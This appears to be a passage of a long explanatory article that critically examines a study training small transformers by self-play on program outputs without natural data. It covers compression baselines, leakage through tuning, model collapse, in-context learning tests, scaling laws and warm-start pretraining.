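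The small learners' error on text, 5.34, is slightly worse than the figure for byte frequencies alone. The comparison isn't exact because the Wikipedia file contains a lot of markup, and compression programs can adapt to a whole file while the learner starts over with every sequence. gzip would do considerably worse than 2.9 on a passage of a few thousand bytes.

A fairer test would give a simple method the same short sequences. For example, a program could count how often each byte value has appeared so far and predict accordingly. If a value has appeared *n* times among the first *t* bytes, the program gives it the probability

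$$p = \frac{n + 1/256}{t + 1}$$

A program that only counts how often each byte value has appeared would start by giving every value a probability of 1/256. It would soon give almost all of the probability to values that have already appeared. By a rough calculation, it would score about 5.2 bits per byte on 255 bytes of ordinary English and about 4.7 on 4,096 bytes. The small learners therefore seem to predict text no better than this program.

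DNA gives a similar result. The learner's error is 2.29 bits, compared with 3 bits from knowing only that eight symbols occur. In a stretch where all the letters have the same case, however, only four symbols occur, and four equally common symbols take 2 bits each. The counter would score about 2.17 on 255 such letters, including the extra bits needed to discover which four they are, but it would do worse where the case changes. The learner could therefore have reached its score on DNA without finding any pattern beyond which letters have appeared recently.

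Counting is a less likely explanation for the results on C code (4.16) and proofs (3.38). Both use many different characters, so knowing how common each one is wouldn't help much more than it does in English prose. Both are also very repetitive. C code has long runs of spaces and names that recur within a few lines, and proofs reuse labels and pieces of formulas. A learner that tended to copy earlier material would do well on both, and would gain less on ordinary text, where exact repetition is rarer.

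Cowsik and colleagues don't compare the learner with a counter or a compression program, but Bloem made this kind of comparison by testing transformers against a Markov model. The Markov model used up to five preceding characters, and Bloem tuned it separately for each dataset, which made it harder to beat. The transformers still beat it on real text and code, so training without natural data can teach more than simple counting.

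However, Bloem's errors can't be compared directly with those in the self-play study. Bloem used 10,000 passages from each dataset and scored only the last character of each passage, when the transformer had the most context. An average over a whole sequence also includes the poor predictions at the beginning.

Henighan and colleagues also trained transformers to predict photographs of 32 × 32 pixels one colour value at a time. The curve they fitted to their results levels off at the equivalent of 3.2 bits per byte. It predicts an error of 3.6 for the computing power needed to train a network of 1 million weights on about 14 billion bytes. The small self-play learners scored 5.96 on planar photographs, a little less than half the way from 8 to 3.6. The photographs came from different collections, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than 2 bits.

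More computing power would narrow these gaps only slowly. If the small learners' error on text followed the fitted curve, a thousand times the computing power would lower it from 5.34 to about 2.3 bits per byte in the most favourable case, where the curve's floor is zero. If the floor were 3 bits per byte, the error would fall only to 4.0.

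## Checking what "zero data" means

The learner's errors on real data are zero-shot only if no information about those data reached it during training. Neither network's weights changed in response to natural data, which rules out the most direct way such information could have reached the learner. But people chose the settings, the reward, the programming language and the network design, and they used real data to make some of those choices.

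### Tuning on web text and DNA

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before a training run. At each network size, Cowsik and colleagues tuned four of them: the size of the learner's update steps, the ratio of the generator's step size to the learner's, the number of sequences per update, and β, which controls how strongly the generator is held to uniform sampling. They changed one setting at a time until no single change improved the score.

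Because the learner's error on the changing programs is a poor measure of progress, the researchers used the average of its errors on web text and DNA as the score. They acknowledge that this introduces "limited leakage".

The leakage is too small to carry facts. Choosing one of *k* options conveys at most log₂ *k* bits. If each of the four settings had five possible values, there would be 625 combinations, and choosing one would convey at most 9.3 bits. Separate choices for five network sizes would convey at most about 46 bits, which is less than the 72 bits that the word "Wednesday" takes up in a text file.

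A few bits can still decide whether training works at all, and they can favour settings that suit the data used for tuning. Text and DNA both use only a small part of the range of byte values, so the best settings for them may be those that make the generator write programs with a narrow range of output. The results on text and DNA are therefore weaker evidence than the others. But the researchers didn't tune on photographs, sound or melodies, and self-play clearly beat uniform sampling there too, so tuning can't explain the whole result.

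They also tuned the uniform-sampling baseline on the same mixture of text and DNA, which makes the comparison fairer. It still isn't perfectly even, because β and the ratio of step sizes give self-play more settings to tune.

To remove this leakage, the researchers could choose the settings by the learner's error on a fixed collection of program outputs, and use natural data only for the final test. They could also train new learners on the programs from each generator and choose the settings that give the highest epiplexity. Comparing the resulting errors with the published ones would show how much the tuning had helped.

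Bloem also seems to have tuned partly on real data, since the validation sets included some of the real text and code. Bloem kept separate portions of both for the final test, a precaution that Cowsik and colleagues don't describe for text and DNA.

### Selecting results after training

The researchers also used natural data to select which results went into the scaling curves. For each dataset, they built the compute-optimal frontier from the combinations of network size, training stage and ensemble size with the lowest errors on that dataset.

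A frontier built this way can never rise, because it tracks the lowest error so far. Even if extra training did nothing and errors varied only by chance, the frontier would keep falling as the number of attempts grew. If that variation followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, the best of 100 attempts would be about 0.13 bits better than the average. The learner's improvement on most datasets is far larger than that, so selection can't explain it. Selection could distort the fitted exponents more, because they depend on small differences between points.

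The researchers could remove the effect of chance by selecting combinations on one half of each dataset and reporting errors on the other half. The frontier would still leave out, by design, any stages where further training makes a learner worse. Plotting the error throughout each run would reveal those stages.

### Human choices in the reward, the language and the network

Cowsik and colleagues chose the alignment reward after a small-scale search, and they don't say which data they used to judge the candidates. Eight of the ten datasets in their published comparison are natural. The other two are random bytes and artificial arithmetic sequences.

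The arithmetic sequences offer a way to check whether the natural data affected the choice of reward. On these sequences alone, the alignment reward had the lowest error, 0.22 bits per byte, followed by the signed version at 0.51. All seven versions rank in the same order as on photographs and melodies, and on text only the top two swap places. Researchers without any natural data could therefore have picked the same reward from these candidates. Repeating the original search with only artificial test data would settle whether the natural data affected the choice.

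The ten shortcut instructions contain a different kind of outside knowledge, since they copy habits of people who write Brainfuck programs. Uniform sampling had the same shortcuts, but a generator that learns when to use them may benefit more. A run with only the original eight instructions would show how much the shortcuts matter, though it would probably take longer to find interesting programs.

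The transformer itself came out of years of experiments on natural data, mostly text. Engineers kept the features that lowered prediction error, so the design may be especially good at learning patterns in text. But it still needs suitable training to predict text well. The small learners that trained on uniformly sampled programs scored 7.75 bits per byte, even though they had the same design.

No single run could remove this influence, because researchers developed the alternatives on natural data as well. Repeating the study with a very different network, such as an LSTM, would at least show whether the result depends on the transformer.

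### Pretrained models that set themselves tasks

*Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data* uses "zero data" much more loosely, to mean that the additional training included no human-written problems. A table in the paper lists the examples used to train various reasoning models. One rival was trained on 8,500 mathematics problems, and another on 484,000 mathematics and coding problems. The entry for the paper's own system is "No data", but the next column gives its starting points as Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which Alibaba had already pretrained on large amounts of natural data.

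In that training, the model sets and solves its own coding tasks, and the computer that runs the code gives correct feedback without human help, much as the tape machine does. But the model must already be able to write working code, because a network with random weights would almost never propose a valid task to practise on.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also uses one model in two roles. A special prompt makes it act as the Challenger, which writes a request *q*. Without that prompt it acts as the Solver, which writes an answer *a*. The answer receives a reward *R*(*q*, *a*), which the Solver tries to raise and the Challenger tries to lower:

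$$\min_{\text{Challenger}}\;\max_{\text{Solver}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(q,a)]$$

The reward can come from checking the answer or from judging which answers are preferable. A model trained on human preferences usually makes those judgements, so they can bring in more human data. The contest also requires a Challenger that can already write sensible requests. A Challenger that started from random weights could keep the reward low just by writing gibberish.

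Both systems can use facts their models learned in pretraining, whereas Cowsik and colleagues' networks start with none. Self-play from random weights has a precedent in a narrower field, formal mathematics. Cowsik and colleagues point to *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2024 paper by Poesia and colleagues whose system also didn't use a pretrained model.

### Models that train on their own imitations

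Training on self-generated data has a poor reputation, largely because of *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They found that when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, the models lose information about the original data, starting with whatever is rare. They called this model collapse.

Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each generation trains on a sample of a thousand words. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing, a model that exactly reproduces the sample's frequencies will never write it, so no later generation can learn it. More words disappear in the same way until only one is left. Real networks also make errors of their own, which later generations can inherit.

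To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a continuation of every passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some passages that it would never have produced. They also got worse at predicting real text, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

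Later research has shown that the outcome depends heavily on whether the older data are kept. The error can grow without limit if each generation discards them. Several studies found that it stays bounded if the data accumulate, according to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026). But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that accumulation only delays the collapse.

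Turgeman and Tirer worked out exactly when new real data prevent collapse in a simple case. Their model estimates only the average and spread of data that follow a bell curve. Each round adds a batch of real and generated data to a growing pool, and the model can't tell the two apart. If a share *sₜ* of batch *t* is real, and the batch makes up a share *wₜ* of the pool once it has been added, the estimates approach the true values if and only if

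$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} s_t\, w_t = \infty$$

With batches of equal size, *wₜ* is roughly 1/*t*. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the estimates eventually become accurate. If the real share shrinks like 1/*t*, the terms shrink like 1/*t*² and the sum is finite, so some error always remains. Still, the expected squared error of the estimated average never exceeds twice its value after the first, fully real batch, even if all later data are generated. In practice the amount of real data still matters, because the estimates improve more and more slowly as the generated share rises above one half.

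### Why model collapse doesn't carry over directly

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, state that collapse becomes inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. Taken literally, this would rule out the improvement that Cowsik and colleagues measured. But Xie and Hu are describing a loop that begins with human data. In their notation, the training data in round *t* are

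$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

where 𝒟₀ is the human data, *p* is the model's own output and λ is the synthetic share. When λ is 1, the model trains only on its own output, and each generation has to imitate the mistakes of the one before.

The learner in self-play never trains on its own predictions. If it predicts 8 after 1, 3, 5, the program still prints 7, and the update corrects the mistake. The learner also has no 𝒟₀ to forget, because it starts from random weights.

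Running programs also produces data that repeated imitation can't. The tape machine can turn a short program and a few random bytes into thousands of bytes that follow a rule, even if neither network could have calculated them. An objection from information theory is that processing a signal can never add information to it, so a computer shouldn't be able to enrich its own data. Bloem replies that valuable training data need structure, and that random noise, which contains the most information, is among the worst material to learn from. Passing noise through a computation, as the tape machine does, can reduce its information while making it partly predictable.

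The generator is more exposed to something like collapse because it trains partly on programs it wrote earlier. If a useful kind of program became rare and then stopped appearing, the generator would have no further examples of it, as with the missing word. Mutation and replay can bring such programs back. The penalty for moving away from uniform sampling also helps because its reference point never changes, so it plays a role similar to fresh real data in the other loop.

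In the test with new learners, programs from later stages were more useful than those from earlier ones, so the generator showed no sign of collapse. This result covers only the stages the researchers tested, and a much longer run could still narrow the range of programs.

### The public claims

The paper describes its work as "an initial proof-of-concept", which is far more modest than the "holy grail" in Wullman's report. Xinhua reported that the model improved "without exposure to real-world information", and The Jerusalem Post said the process didn't require outside sources. Both statements are correct about the data that changed the networks' weights, but neither outlet mentioned that the researchers used real text and DNA to choose the settings.

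Levine went further and said that the team had "disproved this fundamental assumption". The assumption is that AI needs real data, and whether the team disproved it depends on what that means.

The assumption is false if it means that a network must train on natural data before it can predict better than chance, but Bloem had already shown this in 2025. Cowsik and colleagues describe Bloem's work as the closest to theirs in its experiments. Bloem cites earlier transformers that trained on artificial tables and performed remarkably well on tabular prediction tasks. The 2026 study strengthens the evidence by using more kinds of data and a generator that learns.

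The study provides no evidence against the stronger assumption that a model needs natural data to become as useful as today's language models. Its small learners predict text about as well as a program that counts bytes, and the researchers say they don't regard their method as a replacement for natural data.

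## What the learner has acquired, and why it carries over to real data

The learner's average error on text doesn't show whether it does more than count bytes. Cowsik and colleagues also tested it for in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Large language models do this when a user gives them a few solved examples and then a new case. Solomonoff's method works out from a sequence what kind of process is producing it, so if self-play teaches anything like that method, the learner should be able to learn in context too.

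### Six tasks with unstated rules

Each test is a string of bytes made up of solved examples. An example starts with a 0 as a marker, followed by the inputs and then the answer. The last example stops just before the answer. A test of addition with two solved examples might look like this:

0, 20, 35, 55, 0, 200, 100, 44, 0, 37, 94, ?

The right answer is 131. (The second example ends in 44 because values wrap at 256, so 300 becomes 44.) The learner succeeds if it gives the correct byte a higher probability than any other. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time, or once in 256.

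| Task | Example of an input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 5, 9, 2 | 2, 9, 5 |
| Simulate a stack | 250, 1, 250, 2, 251, 2, 250, 3, 251 | 3 |
| Associative recall | 17, after "17, 203" has appeared earlier | 203 |
| Sum | 200, 100 | 44 |
| Maximum | 12, 90, 41 | 90 |
| Minimum | 12, 90, 41 | 12 |

A stack is a pile in which only the top item is accessible. In this task, 250 puts the next byte on top, and 251 removes the top byte, which then appears next in the sequence. In the table's example, 1 and 2 go on, 2 comes off, 3 goes on, and the final 251 removes the 3.

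With enough examples, the learner got almost 100% right on reversal, the stack and associative recall. On the other three tasks, its success rate also rose with the number of examples.

Simple shortcuts can't explain the results on reversal and the stack. A model can repeat an earlier passage by always copying from the same distance back, but to reverse one it has to copy the byte one place back, then the one three places back, then five, and so on. On the stack task, a model could get some answers right by repeating the last byte added. That works when the final removal comes straight after an addition, which happens at least half the time, but it fails on most of the rest. A score near 100% requires keeping track of the bytes further down the stack.

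Associative recall is closer to copying. The test first lists a small dictionary of byte pairs, then repeats pairs from it in random order. The learner has to find the earlier occurrence of the current byte and predict the byte that followed it. Researchers have found small circuits called induction heads that do this in language models. Finzi and colleagues mention them as an example of something a model can learn from one kind of data and reuse on another.

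The two baselines did much worse. Training on uniformly sampled programs produced little sign of in-context learning on any task. Training on random grammars produced strong results on associative recall but weak ones on the other five tasks. This makes sense, since a learner can predict much of a grammar's repetitive output by checking what followed the same bytes before, but gets no practice in adding or comparing numbers.

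### How the learner works out addition

Before seeing any examples, the learner gets 6% to 8% of the maximum and minimum tasks right, at least 15 times the rate of random guessing. Cowsik and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to copy earlier bytes, which always include the largest and smallest inputs.

In the sum task, copying one of the two inputs never works, because the researchers excluded 0 as an input. This makes it easier to follow how the learner changes its approach as it sees more examples. At first it predicts whichever bytes are most common in general. After a few examples it starts copying earlier bytes. After several confident mistakes, it falls back to spreading its probability over many values. After about four examples it begins to get the low four bits of the sum right, and by eight examples the high four bits as well. From then on it becomes steadily more confident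 in the correct answer.

The low and high bits are like the two digits of a number in base 16. For example, 37 is 2 sixteens and 5, and 94 is 5 sixteens and 14. The low digits add up to 19, which leaves 3 and carries 1. The high digits and the carry add up to 8, and 8 sixteens and 3 make 131. A learner that could add only the low digits could narrow the answer from 256 possibilities to the 16 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16. Adding the high digits is harder because the result also depends on the carry, which may be why the learner gets them right later.

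Eight examples cover only a tiny part of the 65,025 possible pairs of inputs, so the learner can't be looking up the answers. It must have acquired something like addition during self-play, and the examples show it when to use it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe how this could work. They treat a network trained on sequences from many sources as an approximation to a predictor that weighs all those sources. If a source ν had weight *w*(ν) at the start, its weight after the data *x* is proportional to

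$$w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

where ν(*x*) is the probability that the source would produce *x*. The network's weights stay fixed, while the weights it implicitly gives to the sources shift with every byte.

Addition gives each correct sum a probability of 1, while blind guessing gives it 1/256. Each example therefore multiplies the weight of addition, relative to guessing, by 256. If addition started at one millionth of the weight of guessing, it would still be behind after two examples, at about 0.07 to 1, but ahead by 17 to 1 after three. The learner needs about eight examples. An ideal predictor would take that long only if it started addition at around one part in 10¹⁹. More plausibly, the learner only roughly approximates an ideal predictor.

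The sum task also resembles the generator's Fibonacci-like sequences, which follow the same addition rule, but it adds a marker and uses a new pair of numbers in every example. Cowsik and colleagues haven't tested whether the learner can add because of those sequences. They suggest studying the learner's internal circuits, or changing which programs it trains on, to find out whether the mathematical sequences contribute to its performance elsewhere.

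### The objection that computation can't create information

The objection that processing can't add information applies to the learner's improvement on natural data too. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. The training procedure is a fairly short computer program, and its only other input is random numbers.
2. No computation can increase the information in its input.
3. Neither the program nor the random numbers contain information about web text, photographs or speech.
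4. The trained learner therefore contains no information about them, so it can't predict them any better than an untrained one.

The second premise has two standard forms. In Shannon's theory, let *W* be some unknown fact about the world, *X* the available data and *Y* anything computed from *X*. The data processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the algorithmic version, *K(x)* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and for any computation *f*,

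$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

with a fixed constant *c*. Running a short program for a year can't produce anything that needs a much longer description than the program and its input.

Both are theorems, and the conclusion is right for facts about the world, such as the spelling of "Wednesday". But the last step, from "contains no information" to "can't predict any better", is a mistake. Finzi and colleagues trace it to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer gains nothing from being told that 37 + 94 = 131, or how to recognise a Fibonacci sequence, because it could work these out instantly. A learner with limited computing power does gain, because it can work them out in advance and store the result in its weights.

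Their example is AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system that taught itself chess and other board games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit in a short program, so by the algorithmic measure the trained network contains hardly more information than that program. Yet the network stores megabytes of learned weights, which took thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips to produce. A player with unlimited time would have no use for the weights, but during an actual game, having them is very different from having only the program.

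Cowsik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own study. An agent with unlimited computing power could use Solomonoff's method directly and would not need self-play. Searching for useful patterns ahead of time helps only when computing power is limited.

Finzi and colleagues also prove that computation can create information for a limited observer, but the proof concerns randomness. A cryptographic random number generator can stretch, say, 256 random bits into a million bits that no reasonably fast program can tell apart from truly random ones. An observer with unlimited time needs only about 256 bits to describe the output. One with a realistic time limit needs nearly a million. (The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, though much of modern cryptography relies on it.)

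Their theorem about learnable structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, it guarantees only that some sources contain an amount of structure that grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the data's length. The evidence that computation can create a useful amount of structure therefore comes mainly from experiments, such as the one in which the model learned slowly and steadily from the cellular automaton under rule 54.

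A related objection uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all predictors do equally well when averaged over every possible task. If self-play improves predictions on some sequences, it must worsen them on others. Bloem accepts this but replies that the average gives every sequence equal weight, including those no one would ever need to predict. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description even 10 bits shorter than its own length, so nearly all possible sequences are patternless. Bloem's argument assumes only that natural data belong to the tiny minority of sequences that come from some computation, perhaps with random input. In the self-play study, training worsened the small learners' predictions on patternless data by only 0.02 bits per byte.

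### Good on average, bad on rare sources

These replies show that what the model learns can carry over to natural data, but not that we should expect it to. Li and Teng's results show why the theory of universal prediction can't guarantee it.

By the loss bound given earlier, an ideal predictor's total error on a source with weight *w* is of order log(1/*w*). A trained network only approximates the ideal. Suppose its average loss over all the training sources is ε bits per sequence higher than the ideal predictor's. Li and Teng prove that its additional error on one particular source can be as large as order

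$$\frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

and that no better guarantee is possible. (They measure error by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities.)

For example, a predictor of 0s and 1s could be perfect except that, after a certain opening that occurs in one sequence in a million, it predicts the next 10,000 symbols by flipping a coin. Each coin flip adds at most 1 bit of loss, so this flaw raises the average loss by at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits per sequence, which no ordinary test would detect. But if a source always begins with that opening and then follows a fixed rule, the predictor guesses at random for 10,000 symbols instead of using the rule.

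Natural data are like that rare source, because hardly any short program prints a passage of English or a photograph of a frog. The learner could therefore predict program outputs almost perfectly on average and still fail on both. Finding out whether it does requires experiments.

The bound on the additional error is much lower when the test resembles the training mix. Averaged over the training sources in proportion to their weights, the additional error is at most about ε. If the test gives some sources up to *C* times their training weight, the additional error is at most of order log *C* + *C*ε. If ε is 0.01 and the sources that matter make up a millionth of the training mix, *C* is a million and the second term is 10,000. Raising their share to one hundredth cuts *C* to 100 and the second term to 1. This is a theoretical argument for changing the mix of programs, as the generator does.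 But applying it requires knowing which sources matter, and the generator's reward contains no information about natural data.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends this analysis to agents that choose actions based on their predictions, and comments briefly on the self-play study. An agent's choices determine which situations it must predict. Suppose a safe action yields a reward of 1 half the time and a risky action yields the same reward 90% of the time. If the training data contain only the safe action, a model can predict those data perfectly while wrongly assigning the risky action only a 10% chance of reward. An agent that relies on this model always chooses the safe action, so its expected reward per round is 0.4 lower than the risky action would give.

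The rarity of a task and the rarity of a way of acting therefore both matter, and their effects can multiply. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of training, and a particular way of acting makes up a share γ of the episodes, the penalty factor for that family under that way of acting can be as large as 1/(λγ). With λ at 10% and γ at 1%, this upper limit is 1,000. Suwandi points out that generating training tasks adaptively, as Cowsik and colleagues do, changes how training is divided among tasks but doesn't add responses to actions that nobody tried. In the example, raising λ to 50% would reduce the limit to 200, but γ would still be 1%. Suwandi adds that if a model generates the missing responses itself, someone still has to show that they match the real environment.

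This doesn't affect the study's own results, because the learner predicts but never acts, but it matters for anyone who hopes to build an agent on such a learner. Suwandi also cautions that these bounds don't explain how any particular trained network behaves, so they can't explain why the learner's error fell.

### Splitting the scaling law in two

Cowsik and colleagues propose an explanation of their own. It starts from the formula with terms for network size *N* and training data *D* that Aghajanyan and colleagues also used, and that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Cowsik and colleagues divide the data term in two:

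$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B_c}{D_c^{\beta}} + \frac{B_u}{D_u^{\gamma}}$$

*D_c* is the amount of contingent information, which is particular to one world or dataset, such as the words of English. *D_u* is the amount of universal structure, which consists of patterns that many sources share, such as copying and nesting. Self-play supplies only universal structure, whereas a web page also supplies contingent information.

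During self-play, *D_c* doesn't change, so its term is a constant and can be added to the floor *E* to make a higher floor *E′*. Now suppose that the amount of universal structure grows as a power of the amount of self-play data *T*, so that *D_u* is proportional to *T*^*s*. Substituting this gives

$$L = E' + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{T^{\gamma s}}$$

The error on natural data should therefore fall as a power law towards a floor that self-play alone can't get below, and the researchers fitted curves of this shape.

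In ordinary training, contingent information and universal structure both grow with the amount of natural data, *D*. If they grow as *D*^*p* and *D*^*q*, the two terms shrink as 1/*D*^(β*p*) and 1/*D*^(γ*q*), and the term that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates. With exponents of 0.1 and 0.3 and 10 billion bytes, for example, the two factors are 0.1 and 0.001. A single exponent fitted to such data would therefore be roughly the smaller of β*p* and γ*q*.

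Since self-play can improve only through universal structure, this is how Cowsik and colleagues arrive at their cautious reading of the similar exponents.

They also use the split to sort existing methods of making synthetic data. Training on formal languages or music before text adds universal structure. Rephrasing the documents in a fixed collection mainly helps a model extract the contingent information already there. If that is right, the best method depends on which of the two is in short supply.

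### Problems with the split

Cowsik and colleagues describe *D_c* as "held fixed at zero" during training. Taken literally, this means the formula fails, because *B_c* divided by zero is infinite, while the learner's measured errors are finite. The learner must therefore be getting some contingent information at test time, and it can only come from the sequence itself, which by the end of a web page has included thousands of bytes of English.

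The researchers nearly make this point in a footnote, where they note that the floor must be higher when the context is finite, but that a learner with unlimited context could in theory learn any subject from the context alone. The floor would then depend on the length of the context. If the contingent term had the exponent of 0.22 that Aghajanyan and colleagues found for text data as a whole, going from 255 bytes of context to 4,096 would cut that term by about 46%. The published errors can't confirm or rule this out because they are averages over whole sequences, but errors listed by position in the sequence could.

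The derivation also assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because its power law in the error comes from an assumed power law for the growth of universal structure. Nobody has measured *D_u* in self-play or in natural data, so the assumption has no independent support. Epiplexity rose as the generator trained, which shows that learnable structure increased, but not that it increased as a power of *T* or that the structure was universal.

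The argument from similar exponents has a gap too. Even if universal structure is what limits ordinary training, the exponents match only if self-play and natural data supply it at similar rates, that is, if *s* is close to *q*. They can also match for no interesting reason. These invented figures show three possibilities:

| What limits ordinary training | Exponent in ordinary training | Exponent in self-play | Match? |
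|---|---|---|---|
| Universal structure, with *s* equal to *q* | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Universal structure, with *s* half of *q* | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |
| Contingent information | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes, by coincidence |

A match is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' reading, and a mismatch would have been weak evidence against it.

Another difficulty is that the argument concerns γ*s*, the exponent for data, while the published exponents describe computing power and so also depend on how much a larger network helps. Solving the earlier conversion formula for the data exponent, with γ*s* in place of β, gives

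$$\gamma s = \frac{\alpha b}{\alpha - b}$$

For web text, *b* is 0.123. If α is 0.18, as in the fits by Aghajanyan and colleagues, γ*s* is 0.39, well above their data exponent of 0.22. If α is 0.34, as in the newer fits, γ*s* is 0.19, well below their data exponent of 0.34. Whether γ*s* is above or below the data exponent therefore depends on the choice of α, and Cowsik and colleagues don't report a value of α for self-play.

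The exponents range widely between datasets, from 0.066 to 0.435, although the same family of learners produced all of them. If universal structure were a single resource that helped with everything in the same way, the exponents should be about equal. The formula can fit the differences if each dataset has its own γ, but then it doesn't predict how quickly the error will fall on a new kind of data.

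### A narrower explanation

A simpler account is that much of the gain comes from learning to notice which bytes are common in the current sequence and which passages repeat. This skill helps with predicting almost any real file. Bloem's similar example of a universal pattern is that a character frequent at the start of a string will probably be frequent at the end. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a transformer trained only on sequences from a designed source that shares the statistics of text but neither its content nor its syntax. The model learns about natural language only from the context.

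This is consistent with the idea of universal structure, since the researchers list copying as an example of it. The disagreement is over how much else the learner uses on natural data besides counting and copying. Cowsik and colleagues also expect it to benefit from recursion and from patterns built out of smaller patterns.

The results on text fit the narrower explanation well. The small learners predict web text about as well as a program that counts bytes, and most of their gain on DNA could come from noticing which few values occur. Random grammars, which give a learner plenty of practice with frequencies and repetition but none with arithmetic, work better than self-play on text and code. In the sum task, the learner's first two strategies were predicting common bytes and copying earlier ones, so these seem to be its defaults.

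This explanation fits images and sound less well. Self-play clearly beat random grammars on both, probably because its learners use the closeness of neighbouring values, which a count of past bytes doesn't capture.

The learner also seems to keep track of which kind of byte comes next in 16-bit recordings, where bytes alternate between the coarse value of the sound wave and its fine detail. If it predicted the coarse bytes as well as it predicts 8-bit speech, at 2.27 bits, and the fine bytes were random, at 8 bits, its average error would be 5.14 bits. Its actual error was 5.02. A program that counted bytes without tracking the alternation would score about 1 bit worse. This calculation is only rough, because the fine bytes of quiet recordings aren't completely random.

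The experiment with shuffled rewards is consistent with this. Shuffling removed much more of the gain on photographs and 16-bit sound than on text and melodies. Perhaps the learner can learn counting and copying from almost any supply of lively programs, while learning the numerical patterns in images and sound depends more on the generator finding the right programs. Nobody has tested this directly.

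The learner's performance on reversal, the stack and addition, along with its error of only 0.22 bits per byte on arithmetic sequences, is the clearest evidence that it can do more than count and copy. A byte counter would do worse than guessing on the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, because it gives higher probability to values it has already seen, and the next 124 values are all new. But these tasks are artificial and similar to the programs the learner trained on, and the ability to add two bytes may be of little use in predicting a web page.

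## Using the trained model as a starting point for real data

The learner predicts text poorly, but its weights might still be a better starting point for ordinary training than random ones. Training a model on artificial data before normal pretraining on natural data is called pre-pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues tried it and describe the experiment in an appendix to their study.

### The warm-start experiment

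The researchers took a learner with 24.4 million weights from the end of self-play and continued training it on natural data. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights. They ran both kinds of training separately on web text, the CIFAR-10 photographs and ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds such as rain and barking dogs.

The datasets were small (about 255 million bytes of text, 146 million of photographs and 152 million of sound), so the networks went through the same data several times. Each run continued until the error on held-out data had almost stopped falling. For each starting point, the researchers tried three learning rates and four strengths of weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero), with four random seeds per combination, and reported the combination with the lowest final error.

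| Data | Bytes until convergence, random weights | Bytes until convergence, self-play weights | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 496 million (3.3 passes) | 320 million (2.1 passes) | 35% |
| Photographs | 588 million (4.0 passes) | 421 million (2.9 passes) | 28% |

The warm-started network also reached every level of error first on text, though the researchers do not report how much training this saved. By the end of training, the gap in error between the two networks had narrowed considerably on all three datasets, so the main benefit was speed.

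The warm start reduced the computing needed but not the amount of natural data used. Both networks went through every photograph and recording at least twice, and the network with random weights needed more repeats. The researchers could test whether a warm start can replace natural data by training both networks on, for example, half of each dataset and comparing their final errors.

The convergence figures also depend on the stopping rule. A network that starts with a lower error has less left to gain, so its progress may fall below the stopping threshold sooner. The warm-started network reached every level of error earlier, which is better evidence of a real head start.

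### What the head start costs

The comparison leaves out the training done during self-play. Cowsik and colleagues treat that training as a one-time requirement, since one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) was the starting point for all three datasets. If that checkpoint came from a run with the full budget of 34.36 billion bytes, the learner had trained on 195 times as many bytes as the warm start saved on sound, and 206 times as many as it saved on photographs. The networks are the same size, so the ratios for computation are about the same.

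Self-play takes more compute than the learner's training alone. Training the generator adds fairly little, because its programs are much shorter than the 4,096 bytes each one prints. Scoring the programs adds more. The reward needs roughly the equivalent of two prediction passes over each output, while a training update needs about three, so scoring adds around two thirds to the learner's training compute. Tuning the self-play settings takes additional compute.

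At about 170 million bytes saved per run, it would take about 200 runs to save as much data as the learner's self-play training used, or about 330 with scoring included. If the researchers tried all 12 combinations of settings with four seeds on each of the three datasets, they started 144 runs from the checkpoint. Those runs would have saved 24.5 billion bytes, or 71% of what the learner used in self-play. A laboratory that runs hundreds of small experiments with one network design could save more data than self-play used, but someone who wants to train a single model would not.

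A single longer run on natural data might save enough training to make up for the earlier training on self-generated data, but only if the saving grew with the length of the run. If the saving stayed at 30%, the run would need about 115 billion bytes, or 4,700 for each of the network's weights. The saving is unlikely to stay that high for so long, because the gap is narrowing.

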